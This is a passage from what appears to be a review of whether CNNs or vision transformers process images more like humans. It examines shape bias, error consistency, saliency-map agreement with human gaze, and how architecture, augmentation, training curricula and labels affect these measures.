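| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

With gradient saliency, ResNet-50 appears to focus on the object much more than MaxViT-S does. With Grad-CAM, MaxViT-S appears to focus on it slightly more. EfficientViT-B2 appears to focus on the object more than the plain ViT does with both of these methods, but much less with a third. Nishankar and colleagues tried to check which methods reflect the networks' actual behaviour by altering parts of the image and correlating the changes in output with the maps. The correlations were all close to zero, so this check could not show which map to believe.

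ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/16 with every method that could run on both. For occlusion, Nishankar and colleagues recorded only whether the map's peak fell inside a box around the object. It did for 95% of images with ResNet-50 and 76% with ViT-B/16, compared with about 60% by chance. However, this is only one pair of networks, they were trained differently, and the hybrid did about as well as the CNN. The benchmark also doesn't measure agreement with people, because a map that stays on the object may highlight a different part of it from the one people use.

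Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared a CNN (ResNet-50) and a ViT with human gaze on images of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They used versions of Grad-CAM for the CNN. For the ViT, they used relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through every layer to the image. Score-CAM is similar to Grad-CAM but doesn't use gradients. The "frozen" ViT kept most of its pretrained weights unchanged. The table gives the average correlation with gaze.

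| Images | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | ViT | ViT, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Faces | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The CNN's maps match human gaze clearly better than the ViT's on birds and faces, but they have a built-in advantage. They come from a coarser grid (14 × 14, compared with 28 × 28 for the ViT), which makes them smoother, and a gaze map is itself a smooth blur around the places where people looked. On X-rays, the CNN is level with the ViT or well ahead of it, depending on which of the two methods one uses. The choice of score can also reverse the conclusion, since freezing the ViT lowered its correlation with gaze on X-rays but raised another measure of overlap, Jensen–Shannon similarity, from 0.48 to 0.65.

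Patch-removal tests don't rely on maps. In 2021, Naseer and colleagues found that ViTs could still recognise photographs with far more patches removed than CNNs could. This made ViTs seem less dependent on any one region, but the ResNets in that comparison were trained with older recipes. The test also measures only how well a network copes with missing parts of an image, and a network and a person could both cope well while relying on quite different parts.

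The evidence so far doesn't show that either CNNs or ViTs generally do better at using the same parts of an image as people. The same ViT can appear more or less human-like than a CNN depending on the attribution method, and changes in training have larger effects than the known differences between designs. In Fel and colleagues' study, training with the harmonizer raised one ViT's agreement with people by 44 percentage points. DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt, both CNNs, differed by only 16 points, and the ordinary ViT fell between them.

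## Hybrids, large kernels and brain-inspired designs

Engineers designed most of the networks discussed so far for accuracy, so any resemblance to human vision was a by-product. Some designs change one part of a network for a specific purpose, such as letting it combine information from a larger area of the image or copying a property of the brain. That purpose usually implies a prediction about what the network will learn, which the three yardsticks can test.

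### Transformers with more local processing

Swin computes attention only within small windows of neighbouring patches. It shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. It also merges patches between stages so that later windows cover more of the image. CMT is a hybrid that keeps attention across the whole image but adds convolutions that process each neighbourhood.

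Kim and colleagues argue that a plain ViT captures broad context but encodes local detail poorly, so more local processing should make it better at recognising shapes. In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that Swin's windows are a handicap because they limit how far each layer can reach. Kim and colleagues' results give some support to both views. In the table, sensitivity scores come from REFINED-BIAS, and shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the shape and texture scores. The cue-conflict column uses each network's top prediction among all 1,000 labels.

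| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, REFINED-BIAS (%) | Shape preference, cue-conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 53 | 27 |
| ViT-B | 79.0 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 53 | 34 |
| Swin-S | 82.9 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 51 | 21 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 52 | 24 |
| CMT-S | 83.3 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 58 | 32 |
| CMT-B | 84.5 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 59 | 33 |

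Swin and CMT are both more sensitive to shape than the plain ViTs on REFINED-BIAS. On cue-conflict images, however, Swin's shape preference is lower than the ViTs', and CMT-B's is about the same as ViT-B's. Kim and colleagues take this as a failure of the cue-conflict test, but the two tests give similar results for Swin. Swin recognises shapes slightly better than a ViT does and textures much better, so its shape preference falls a little on REFINED-BIAS too. The results do conflict for CMT, at least at the larger size.

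CMT's gain is also harder than Swin's to explain by accuracy alone. Both classify ImageNet photographs better than the plain ViTs, and a better classifier might rank the right label higher on any kind of image. That could explain Swin's results, but CMT is more sensitive to shape than the plain ViTs and slightly less sensitive to texture. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the added convolutions, because all six networks were trained with mixed augmentation but not necessarily with the same recipe. Part of the benefit may also be specific to the test, because its shape images are thin white contours, which may be hard to detect with a network that starts with 16-pixel patches.

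ConViT, from 2021, imposes locality less strictly. Each of its modified attention heads combines two sets of weights, one based on the patches' content and one on their relative positions, and a learned gate sets the balance. At the start of training, the position weights make the heads imitate a convolution, much as in Cordonnier and colleagues' proof. Training can then adjust the gate so that a head relies on content instead. In Wilson's terms, this is a soft bias, while Swin's windows are a hard one. ConViT would probably behave more like a CNN when data are scarce and more like a plain ViT when they are plentiful.

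Kim and colleagues did not test ConViT or any state-space model. State-space models such as Vision Mamba read the patches in sequence and carry information forward in a running summary, instead of comparing every patch with every other. Distant patches can influence each other only through this summary, so success with one kind of long-range connection may not carry over to the other.

### Very large filters

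A CNN can also use information from a wide area of the image without attention, by using larger filters. Fifteen layers of 3 × 3 filters have the same nominal window as one 31 × 31 filter, but their output depends much more on pixels near the centre. By Luo and colleagues' formula, matching the spread of a single 31 × 31 layer would take 120 layers of 3 × 3 filters.

Ding and colleagues built RepLKNet, a CNN with filters 31, 29, 27 and 13 positions wide in its four stages. Each large filter works on a single feature map instead of all of them at once, so the network has only 10.4% more weights and needs 18.6% more computation than it would with 3 × 3 filters throughout. For a 224-pixel photograph, the feature maps in the last two stages are 14 and 7 positions wide, so filters 27 and 13 positions wide can reach the entire map from any position. Attention can do this too, but the filters' weights,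 unlike attention's, don't depend on the content of the image.

RepLKNet had a larger effective receptive field than the ResNets, as predicted. Ding and colleagues measured how much each pixel contributed to the centre of the last feature map, using photographs enlarged to 1,024 pixels. The smallest central area containing half of the contribution, measured on a logarithmic scale, covered 43.2% of the image for RepLKNet, compared with 3.2% for ResNet-101 and 3.9% for the deeper ResNet-152.

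On the cue-conflict test, RepLKNet had a clearly higher shape bias than Swin-B, though Ding and colleagues plot the scores without giving numbers. The two networks are similar in size, with 79 and 88 million weights, and both reach 83.5% on ImageNet when trained on it alone. Ding and colleagues tested versions trained on ImageNet and versions trained first on ImageNet-21k (which they call ImageNet-22K). A RepLKNet with 3 × 3 filters scored about the same as ResNet-152, which suggests that the large filters, rather than the rest of the design, raised the score. However, the small-filter and large-filter models may not have been trained identically, because Ding and colleagues compared filter sizes after 120 passes through the data but trained the main 31 × 31 model for 300.

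RepLKNet's designers conclude that shape bias depends on the effective receptive field rather than on the form of self-attention. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that CNNs with larger receptive fields tend to be more sensitive to shape. The evidence from RepLKNet is a ratio on a single test, so it doesn't show whether the network became better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) has the same limitation. It reports that a successor, UniRepLKNet, made 20% more of its decisions by shape than RepLKNet when both had trained on ImageNet-21k.

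Larger filters improved accuracy less. Going from 3 × 3 to the largest filters raised ImageNet accuracy only from 82.1% to 83.1%, and 13 × 13 filters already achieved nearly all of that gain. On ADE20K, where the network has to label every pixel of a scene, the score rose from 46.1 to 49.2. The small gain on ImageNet is what one would expect if small patches are enough to classify most of its photographs.

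Large filters also need help learning small patterns. Ding and colleagues trained a small filter alongside each large one, then merged the two. In MobileNet V2, a compact CNN, this raised accuracy with 13 × 13 filters from 72.5% to 73.2%. With 73 million training images, RepLKNet no longer needed the small filters. Focusing on nearby pixels thus made learning easier mainly when data were limited, as it does for ViTs.

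### Filters and pooling with gaps

Dilation widens a filter without adding weights. It spaces out the weights of a 3 × 3 filter to cover a larger area, skipping the positions in between. These gaps can reduce accuracy. In Ding and colleagues' tests with MobileNet V2, full 9 × 9 filters reached 72.7% accuracy on ImageNet, while 3 × 3 filters dilated to cover the same area reached 57.2%.

Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier (2024), in *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans*, tested a more flexible version of dilated convolution, in which training adjusts the position of each weight as well as its value. They used it to replace the ordinary convolutions in eight CNNs and hybrids, trained the networks on ImageNet and compared their Grad-CAM maps with the ClickMe maps. Agreement rose in seven of the eight networks.

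That count depends on the method, since agreement rose in only five networks with ordinary Grad-CAM. Ordinary Grad-CAM failed on CAFormer and ConvFormer, apparently because negative activations cancelled out positive ones, so Chamas and colleagues removed the negative values before adding up the maps. They also discarded weak values, using the cut-off that gave the best results on ClickMe.

The gains were also small with the modified method. ConvNeXt-Base rose from 0.757 to 0.785 and ResNet-50 from 0.713 to 0.726. Two of the seven gains were below 0.002, which is less than the variation of about 0.004 across three training runs of one network. The three ConvNeXts are the best evidence, since they improved with both methods, and ConvNeXt-Tiny rose from 0.670 to 0.756 with ordinary Grad-CAM. Before the change, the two kinds of hybrid in the study had the highest and lowest agreement of all,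 with 0.793 for a version of FastViT and 0.557 for CAFormer.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried to widen a network's view without retraining its filters. They doubled the spacing between the positions that max-pooling compares in an ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet. They then trained only a new final classifier on each of six small datasets. For comparison, they used a ResNeXt-50 with dilated 3 × 3 filters throughout, trained on ImageNet in that form. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

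| Images | Ordinary | Dilated max-pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |

Sawada and colleagues interpret the results for dilated pooling as a shift towards shape, with an expected loss of accuracy on images rich in texture. The evidence is not strong, because accuracy rose on only two of the six datasets and fell on sketches, which have almost no texture.

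A standard ResNeXt-50 has only one max-pooling layer, close to the input, so the change widens its receptive field by about four pixels. A simpler explanation for the losses is that the frozen filters received coarser input than they were trained on. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, where the original filters had an advantage. The study didn't include cue-conflict images or human participants, so it doesn't show that the network became more human-like.

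The network with dilated filters throughout provides stronger evidence that a wider view helps. It outperformed the ordinary network on five datasets, most clearly on drawn images, but its accuracy on dog breeds fell by 26.5 points.

### Recurrence

An ordinary CNN processes an image in a single pass, while the brain's visual areas also send signals back and process the same input repeatedly. CORnet-S imitates this by running some of its layers several times on their own output. Its designers arrived at it after testing hundreds of architectures. CORnet-S led the Brain-Score benchmark when it was introduced and reproduced some of the timing of object recognition in monkeys.

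None of this made the network's errors more human-like. On cue-conflict images, its κ with people was about the same as ResNet-50's, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Its highest agreement with any person was lower than the lowest agreement between any two people. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that recurrence doesn't necessarily change a network's behaviour.

However, the experiment may have been a poor test of recurrence because people saw each image only briefly, followed by a noise pattern, which left little time for recurrent processing to affect their answers. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that recurrence may help most with difficult images.

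### A fixed front end

VOneNet replaces the first layers of a CNN with a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The model consists of Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation and stay fixed during training. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) used an AlexNet version for comparison, in which the V1 model has 256 channels with settings drawn from recordings of macaque V1 cells.

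The expected benefit is robustness to noise and other corruptions. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, trained networks with and without such front ends on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested them on corrupted images. The V1 stage raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on these images by 10.3% relative to the ordinary network. Adding a model of the retina before the V1 stage increased the gain to 18.1%, but the network lost 4% of its accuracy on clean images. The benefit also depends on the network behind the front end, since the V1 stage alone improved a VGG-16 by only 2.8%.

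The biological detail seems to matter. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared filters that followed the measured properties of V1 cells with filters whose properties were spread evenly, and the filters based on V1 measurements gave 8.72% higher robustness. But robustness is not one of the three yardsticks, and a robust network can still make errors unusually unlike those of humans, as Noisy Student did. It is also unclear how a front end that filters stripes would help a network use the arrangement of an object's parts.

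### Keeping only the strongest responses

Recordings from macaque V1 suggest that only four to six of about 1,000 neurons respond strongly to any given natural image. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) imitated this with a top-k rule, which keeps the strongest responses in each feature map, such as the top 10% or 20%, and sets the rest to zero. The analogy is loose, because every filter still responds somewhere in every image, whereas most of the recorded neurons hardly responded to a given image.

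The idea is that strong responses mark the parts of an object and weak ones fill in its texture. When Li and colleagues added the rule to already trained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks, shape bias rose to about the level of the best transformers in their comparison. As with RepLKNet, a higher ratio alone doesn't show that the networks recognised more shapes.

A second experiment avoids that problem by measuring accuracy. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, with and without the top-k rule, and tested it on copies of the images with the texture replaced. The rule raised accuracy from 49.3% to 55.4% on one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the other, with no loss on ordinary photographs. The test was easy, though, because the classes were chosen for their distinctive shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*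 found that sparsity had little or no effect on configural shape processing.

### Gains on more than one yardstick

Widening the network's view is the only change in this section supported by both shape tests and tests of which image regions the model relies on. Large filters raised shape bias, and filters with learned spacing slightly improved agreement with the ClickMe maps. But these results come from different networks that widened the view in different ways, so no single design has yet shown both gains.

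In Athreya and Malladi's small silhouette test, Swin beats a plain ViT on both shape sensitivity and error consistency (κ) with people, but it does not do so on cue-conflict images. CMT and top-k sparsity show gains only on shape. CORnet-S made no more human-like errors than ResNet-50, and VOneNet's measured benefit is robustness.

Ding and colleagues also trained ConvNeXts with 31 × 31 filters instead of the usual 7 × 7 ones, using the same data and number of passes for both, which allows a cleaner test of the wider view. Testing such a pair with REFINED-BIAS, an error-consistency experiment and the ClickMe comparison would show whether one architectural change can improve results on all three.

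## Changing the data, augmentation and objective while keeping the architecture

Researchers can also keep the architecture fixed and change the training. In two examples described earlier, a modern training recipe more than doubled ResNet-50's score on images whose local shape had been broken up by shuffling, and SigLIP solved over three times as many anagrams as a label-trained ViT with the same backbone. Other studies have changed the images, the labels, the objective, or the question used to test a trained model.

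### Painting over the textures

Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on either ordinary photographs or Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which they replaced the original textures with those of paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached a top-five accuracy of 92.9% on photographs but only 16.4% on stylised pictures. The same architecture trained on stylised pictures reached 79.0% on stylised pictures and 82.6% on photographs. The features learned from stylised pictures therefore carried over to photographs much better than features learned from photographs carried over to stylised pictures. Some of the 82.6% may be left over from earlier training, though, because the network trained on stylised pictures started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

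Stylised training raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81% and also shifted AlexNet and VGG-16 towards shape. The benefits for accuracy and robustness are less straightforward. In the table, corruption error is the average error over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and snow, and lower is better. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects in everyday scenes.

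| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised pictures | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylised images, which had the 81% shape bias, lost 16 points of accuracy and was no more robust on this benchmark than the ordinary network. The gains came from training on both stylised and ordinary images. On a separate set of distortions, the stylised-only network beat the ordinary one on almost everything except blur, so whether it is more robust depends partly on which distortions are tested.

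### Crops, noise and colour

Training on stylised images changes the data drastically, and people don't grow up seeing such images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried milder changes. They first tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shape when the labels require it. They used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large picture of another. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data to learn the large letter. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches did better on the small letters. Ordinary CNNs can evidently learn shape, so something about ImageNet training must lead them to rely on texture.

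Random cropping is one cause of lower shape bias. The standard training recipe cuts out a piece covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and enlarges it. A small crop from a photograph of a dog can show its fur but not its outline. Replacing random crops with a fixed central crop raised shape bias by five to nine points in each of four CNNs, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by three to nine points.

Changing the appearance of the images also raised shape bias. In a ResNet-50 trained with random crops, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 30.7% with added noise, 25.8% with colour distortion and 25.2% with blur, each used alone. Rotating the photographs by quarter turns had no effect. The effects added up when Hermann and colleagues combined the changes. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above, and the shape and texture columns give the share of cue-conflict images that the network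 classified by each cue.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
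| + augmentation on more images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias doesn't come only from fewer texture answers. Accuracy on sketches stopped improving once the crops were large, although the last two steps added another 13.5 points of shape bias.

Changing the objective had smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to predict how far a photograph had been rotated, which raised shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%. Most of this increase came from a drop in texture answers, from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. SimCLR, a contrastive method, reached a shape bias of 37.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation and training schedule reached 40.4%, which suggests that SimCLR's gain came from the augmentation rather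 than the contrastive objective. Which of the two matters can depend on the measure, however. In the mouse-cortex experiment, the evidence favored the objective, because heavier augmentation alone did not bring AlexNet closer to the recordings.

They also changed the architecture. AlexNet had a shape bias about eight points higher than ResNet-50 when both learned from labels. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of every convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, against 23.2% for the original trained with the same settings. This well-matched comparison shows that letting the weights depend on the image's content doesn't by itself reduce texture bias. But the attention covered only 7 × 7 neighbourhoods, so the comparison doesn't test the long-range attention of a ViT.

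Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training images matter most, and their results support this for shape bias. They did not measure error consistency or compare the image regions that models and people use. The conclusion may not hold for errors, since Tuli and colleagues' fine-tuning with similar augmentations raised a ResNet's shape bias but lowered its error consistency (κ) with people.

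### Training that starts with poor vision

Newborns see a blurred, pale world with little contrast, and Lu and colleagues built a training schedule that imitates how vision improves with age. They fitted curves to decades of measurements of human vision from birth to 25 years, then processed every training image to match the network's simulated age. The images are degraded at first and nearly unaltered by the end of training, while all testing uses sharp images.

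Acuity sets the amount of blur. For an image w pixels wide and an acuity x, written as a fraction, the standard deviation of the blur in pixels is:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x)

At an acuity of 20/600, a 224-pixel photograph gets a blur of about 9 pixels, and at the normal adult 20/20 it gets 0.3. Colour fades in as a weighted mixture of the greyscale and full-colour versions. For contrast, the program splits the image into its spatial frequencies and deletes every component weaker than a threshold:

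T = β P_max (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the strength of the strongest component, C is contrast sensitivity at age t on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings. As C approaches 1, the threshold drops to zero and the faint detail returns.

Lu and colleagues trained several versions of ResNet-50 on ecoset. The ordinary version had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. When each pass through the data represented four months, shape bias rose to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. At two months per pass, shape bias reached 0.83, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points. At one month per pass, shape bias reached 0.90, which is within the human range. Shape bias also rose substantially in all eight other architectures they tried, which included both CNNs and ViTs.

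Most of the effect comes from contrast. In an experiment with the two-month version, contrast development alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, acuity alone gave 0.41, and all three together gave 0.85. Deleting weak frequencies removes much of an image's texture, so the method may work partly as a milder form of stylisation. The order of the stages apparently contributes too, because when Lu and colleagues trained a network on the same mixture of alterations in random order, it made fewer shape-based choices than the network that followed the human order.

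The schedule affected more than the cue-conflict score. On scenes arranged so that their contents form the outline of a hidden object, the one-month version identified the hidden shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and only 14.3% for one trained on stylised images, despite its high shape bias. The four-month version, the one that lost no accuracy, scored only 16.4%. Grad-CAM maps of the two-month version highlighted the object more and the background less, but Lu and colleagues did not compare them with maps from people, and their main tests did not include error consistency.

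A cruder curriculum has a similar effect on the maps. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (Li, Liu and Lee, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on line drawings before colour photographs. Its accuracy on a ten-class set rose from 68.8% to 73.6%, and its Grad-CAM maps more often had a single compact region instead of several scattered ones. The study has no human maps for comparison, so the compact region isn't necessarily the one a person would use.

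### Do people need more pictures?

Networks have become robust to distorted images mainly by training on far more images. If people became robust the same way, young children should be much worse than adults at recognizing distorted images. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested this with 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15. They saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet. One experiment used pictures with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white, and another used warped pictures.

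Huber and colleagues found that four- to six-year-olds already did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet. Like adults, the children relied on shape when shape and texture conflicted. The researchers estimated how many "images" a child of each age had seen and concluded that children need relatively little data to become this robust.

The estimate depends on how one converts years of continuous looking into a number of images, and no one knows the right conversion. The early onset of robustness doesn't depend on that conversion, and it makes the sheer number of images an unlikely explanation. It's compatible with Lu and colleagues' idea, because a four-year-old has already been through the blurriest stage. It's equally compatible with the alternative that Huber and colleagues name, a suitable inductive bias in the brain, which would count in favour of architecture.

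### Eight labels instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, changed only the labels. They took a trained network's features for all the ImageNet images, found the direction along which the images varied most, and split the images at the median. Splitting along the top n directions gives 2ⁿ classes. With eight classes, each label carries at most three bits, compared with about ten for the usual 1,000.

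They then trained new networks on these labels and compared them with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices made by 12,340 people. The score is a rank correlation, which is high when the pairs of objects that people consider most alike are also the pairs that the network represents most similarly. A small AlexNet-style CNN trained on eight classes scored higher than the same network trained on 1,000 classes and higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Coarse-label networks trained on only 10,000 images still scored higher than the 1,000-class network trained on the full dataset. The advantage of coarse labels on these judgments also appeared in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16, though with only one trained network per condition.

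The labels for the best networks came from CLIP's features, so they carried a little of what CLIP had learned from 400 million captions. To address this, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand by combining three distinctions, which were natural or artificial, large or small, and indoors or outdoors. Networks trained on these classes also did better on the human judgments than networks trained on the 1,000 classes, but by a smaller margin. However, Mehta and Bonner chose the distinctions because they are known to organise human vision, so both sets of labels drew on some knowledge of people.

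The result concerns representational alignment, which is not one of the three yardsticks. The measure also favors training on coarse labels, because people see two animals as alike and an animal and an engine as different. A network that separates such groups will score well even if it can't tell a cat from a dog. The eight-class network did better for 82% of individual objects, but each object's score covers its similarity to objects of every kind, so broad groups can dominate there too. The main experiments don't test whether these networks classify cue-conflict images by shape.

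### Twenty-two billion weights

Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained a ViT of that size on about 4 billion images with a set of 30,000 labels. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, one version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest of any model at the time. Of the versions fine-tuned at other image sizes, one had the highest error consistency with people and another had the best accuracy on distorted images.

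The model was larger than earlier ViTs and was trained on far more data than most of them. Dehghani and colleagues try to separate the two effects on another task, estimating the distance to objects in driving scenes. The error fell from 0.024 for a ViT with 4 billion weights to 0.021 for the new model. Both had learned from the same images, so size does seem to help. Dehghani and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.027 for ViT-L to 0.024 for the 4-billion-weight ViT to data, but ViT-L has only about 300 million weights, so that comparison also mixes size with data. They report no such breakdown for shape bias. They also tested no CNN of this size, so it remains unclear whether the 87% shape bias required a transformer.

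### Image generators as classifiers

A text-to-image model draws pictures from descriptions, and its training involves no classification. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three of them into classifiers without further training. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. For these, they added noise to a test image and had the model remove it again with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog", once for each class. The chosen class is the one whose prompt restores the image best:

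answer = the class y that minimises the average of w_t ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x is the image, x_t is the image with noise level t, x̃ is the model's reconstruction, and w_t is the weight for noise level t. The third model, Parti, is a transformer that directly computes the probability of an image given each description.

The table compares them with other models. Accuracy and κ are averages over the 17 sets of altered images from *Partial success*, and ViT-22B is the ViT with 22 billion weights.

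| Model | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy (%) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93 | 69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92 | 58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, one prompt per class | 80 | 55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 80 prompts per class | 57 | 71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87 | 80 | 0.26 |
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet-21k | 42 | 73 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57 | 57 | 0.24 |
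| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78 | 43 | 0.18 |

All three generators reached the human range for shape bias, 92% to 99% for individual people. Error consistency (κ) changed much less. Imagen's κ was the highest of any model tested but still well below the agreement between people. Parti had a shape bias of 92%, but its κ was lower than CLIP's.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise used in diffusion training increases shape bias, because it buries fine detail and could push a model towards the broad outline. To test this, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same kind of noise. Shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images as well. This is the cleanest experiment in the paper, because neither the architecture nor the photographs changed. With noise in the test images, however, the network's errors became less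 like people's even as its shape bias rose (κ fell from 0.21 to 0.18), and its accuracy fell from 56% to 43%.

Noise can't fully explain the generators' results, because Parti isn't a diffusion model. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the three generators also differ from the other models, and from one another, in architecture, data, size and language encoder. Imagen works on images only 64 pixels wide, which leaves little fine texture to rely on, but Stable Diffusion scored 93% at 512 pixels.

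### Changing the question

CLIP's two rows come from the same network with the same weights. Describing each class with 80 prompts instead of one lowered its shape bias from 80% to 57%, a larger gap than most of those between architectures.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* studies this more systematically in vision-language models, which pass an encoded image to a large language model. When given the 16 classes as a multiple-choice question, these models had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%, far higher than a label-trained ResNet-50's. The paper suggests that combining vision with language changes how a model uses visual cues.

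Its own comparison of 11 such models with their image encoders casts doubt on this as a general rule. Shape bias rose significantly in two models, by 4.2 and 7.4 points, and fell significantly in two others, by 3.9 and 9.5. The average change across all 11 was close to zero. Most of these models' difference from ResNet-50 was therefore already present in the encoders, which had learned from captions.

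Prompts can still shift the balance between shape and texture. Some prompts asked for the main shape or texture. Others came from a second language model, which repeatedly proposed new wordings and was told the shape bias each one produced. Prompting alone moved shape bias to as low as 49% and as high as 72% without much effect on accuracy, and steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape. The encoder must therefore pass on information about both cues, and the shape-bias score partly depends on which cue the rest of the system reports. The paper calculates error consistency only between each model and its own encoder, so it doesn't show whether prompting makes errors more human-like.

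### Why this doesn't measure architecture

Most of these experiments use one or two architectures. They show that training can change a network a great deal, but they don't measure how much architecture matters, because they vary it little or not at all.

The effect sizes also can't be compared fairly. Stylised training raised ResNet-50's shape bias by 59 points, while the label-trained ViTs scored seven to ten points higher than ConvNeXt. But replacing every texture in the dataset is an extreme change in training, whereas ConvNeXt and ViT are both mainstream designs that can combine information from distant parts of the image. A comparably extreme change in architecture would be switching to something like BagNet.

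Three of the studies do better by testing more than one architecture. Hermann and colleagues trained two architectures with each of several objectives and found that the objectives ranked in much the same order in both, so the effects of architecture and objective were largely independent. Lu and colleagues' schedule and Mehta and Bonner's coarse labels each worked in several CNNs and in ViTs. The benefits are therefore unlikely to depend on one design, but these results show only the direction of the training effect, not its size relative to the effect of architecture.

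Architecture and training data can also interact. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and BagNet-33 on both the ordinary and stylised versions of ImageNet. With ordinary photographs, ResNet-50's top-five accuracy was 92.9% and BagNet-33's was 86.4%, a gap of 6.5 points. With stylised pictures, the figures were 79.0% and 48.9%, a gap of 30 points. The gap was more than four times as large when local texture no longer indicated the class.

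## Separating architecture from training in judgments and brain data

To measure how much architecture matters, researchers have to vary both the architecture and the training. Many of the studies that do this measure representational alignment, comparing models with either people's judgments of which objects are alike or recordings of brain activity.

### Crediting the right cause

The simplest way to isolate the effect of architecture is to train a CNN and a ViT on the same images, with the same objective and recipe. If their scores differ by more than those of two CNNs that started from different random weights, the architecture is responsible. This result holds only for that training, since the gap could shrink or reverse with other images or another objective.

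A factorial design deals with this by training every architecture in every way. The score of architecture a after training t then splits into several parts:

score = μ + α_a + β_t + γ_at + ε

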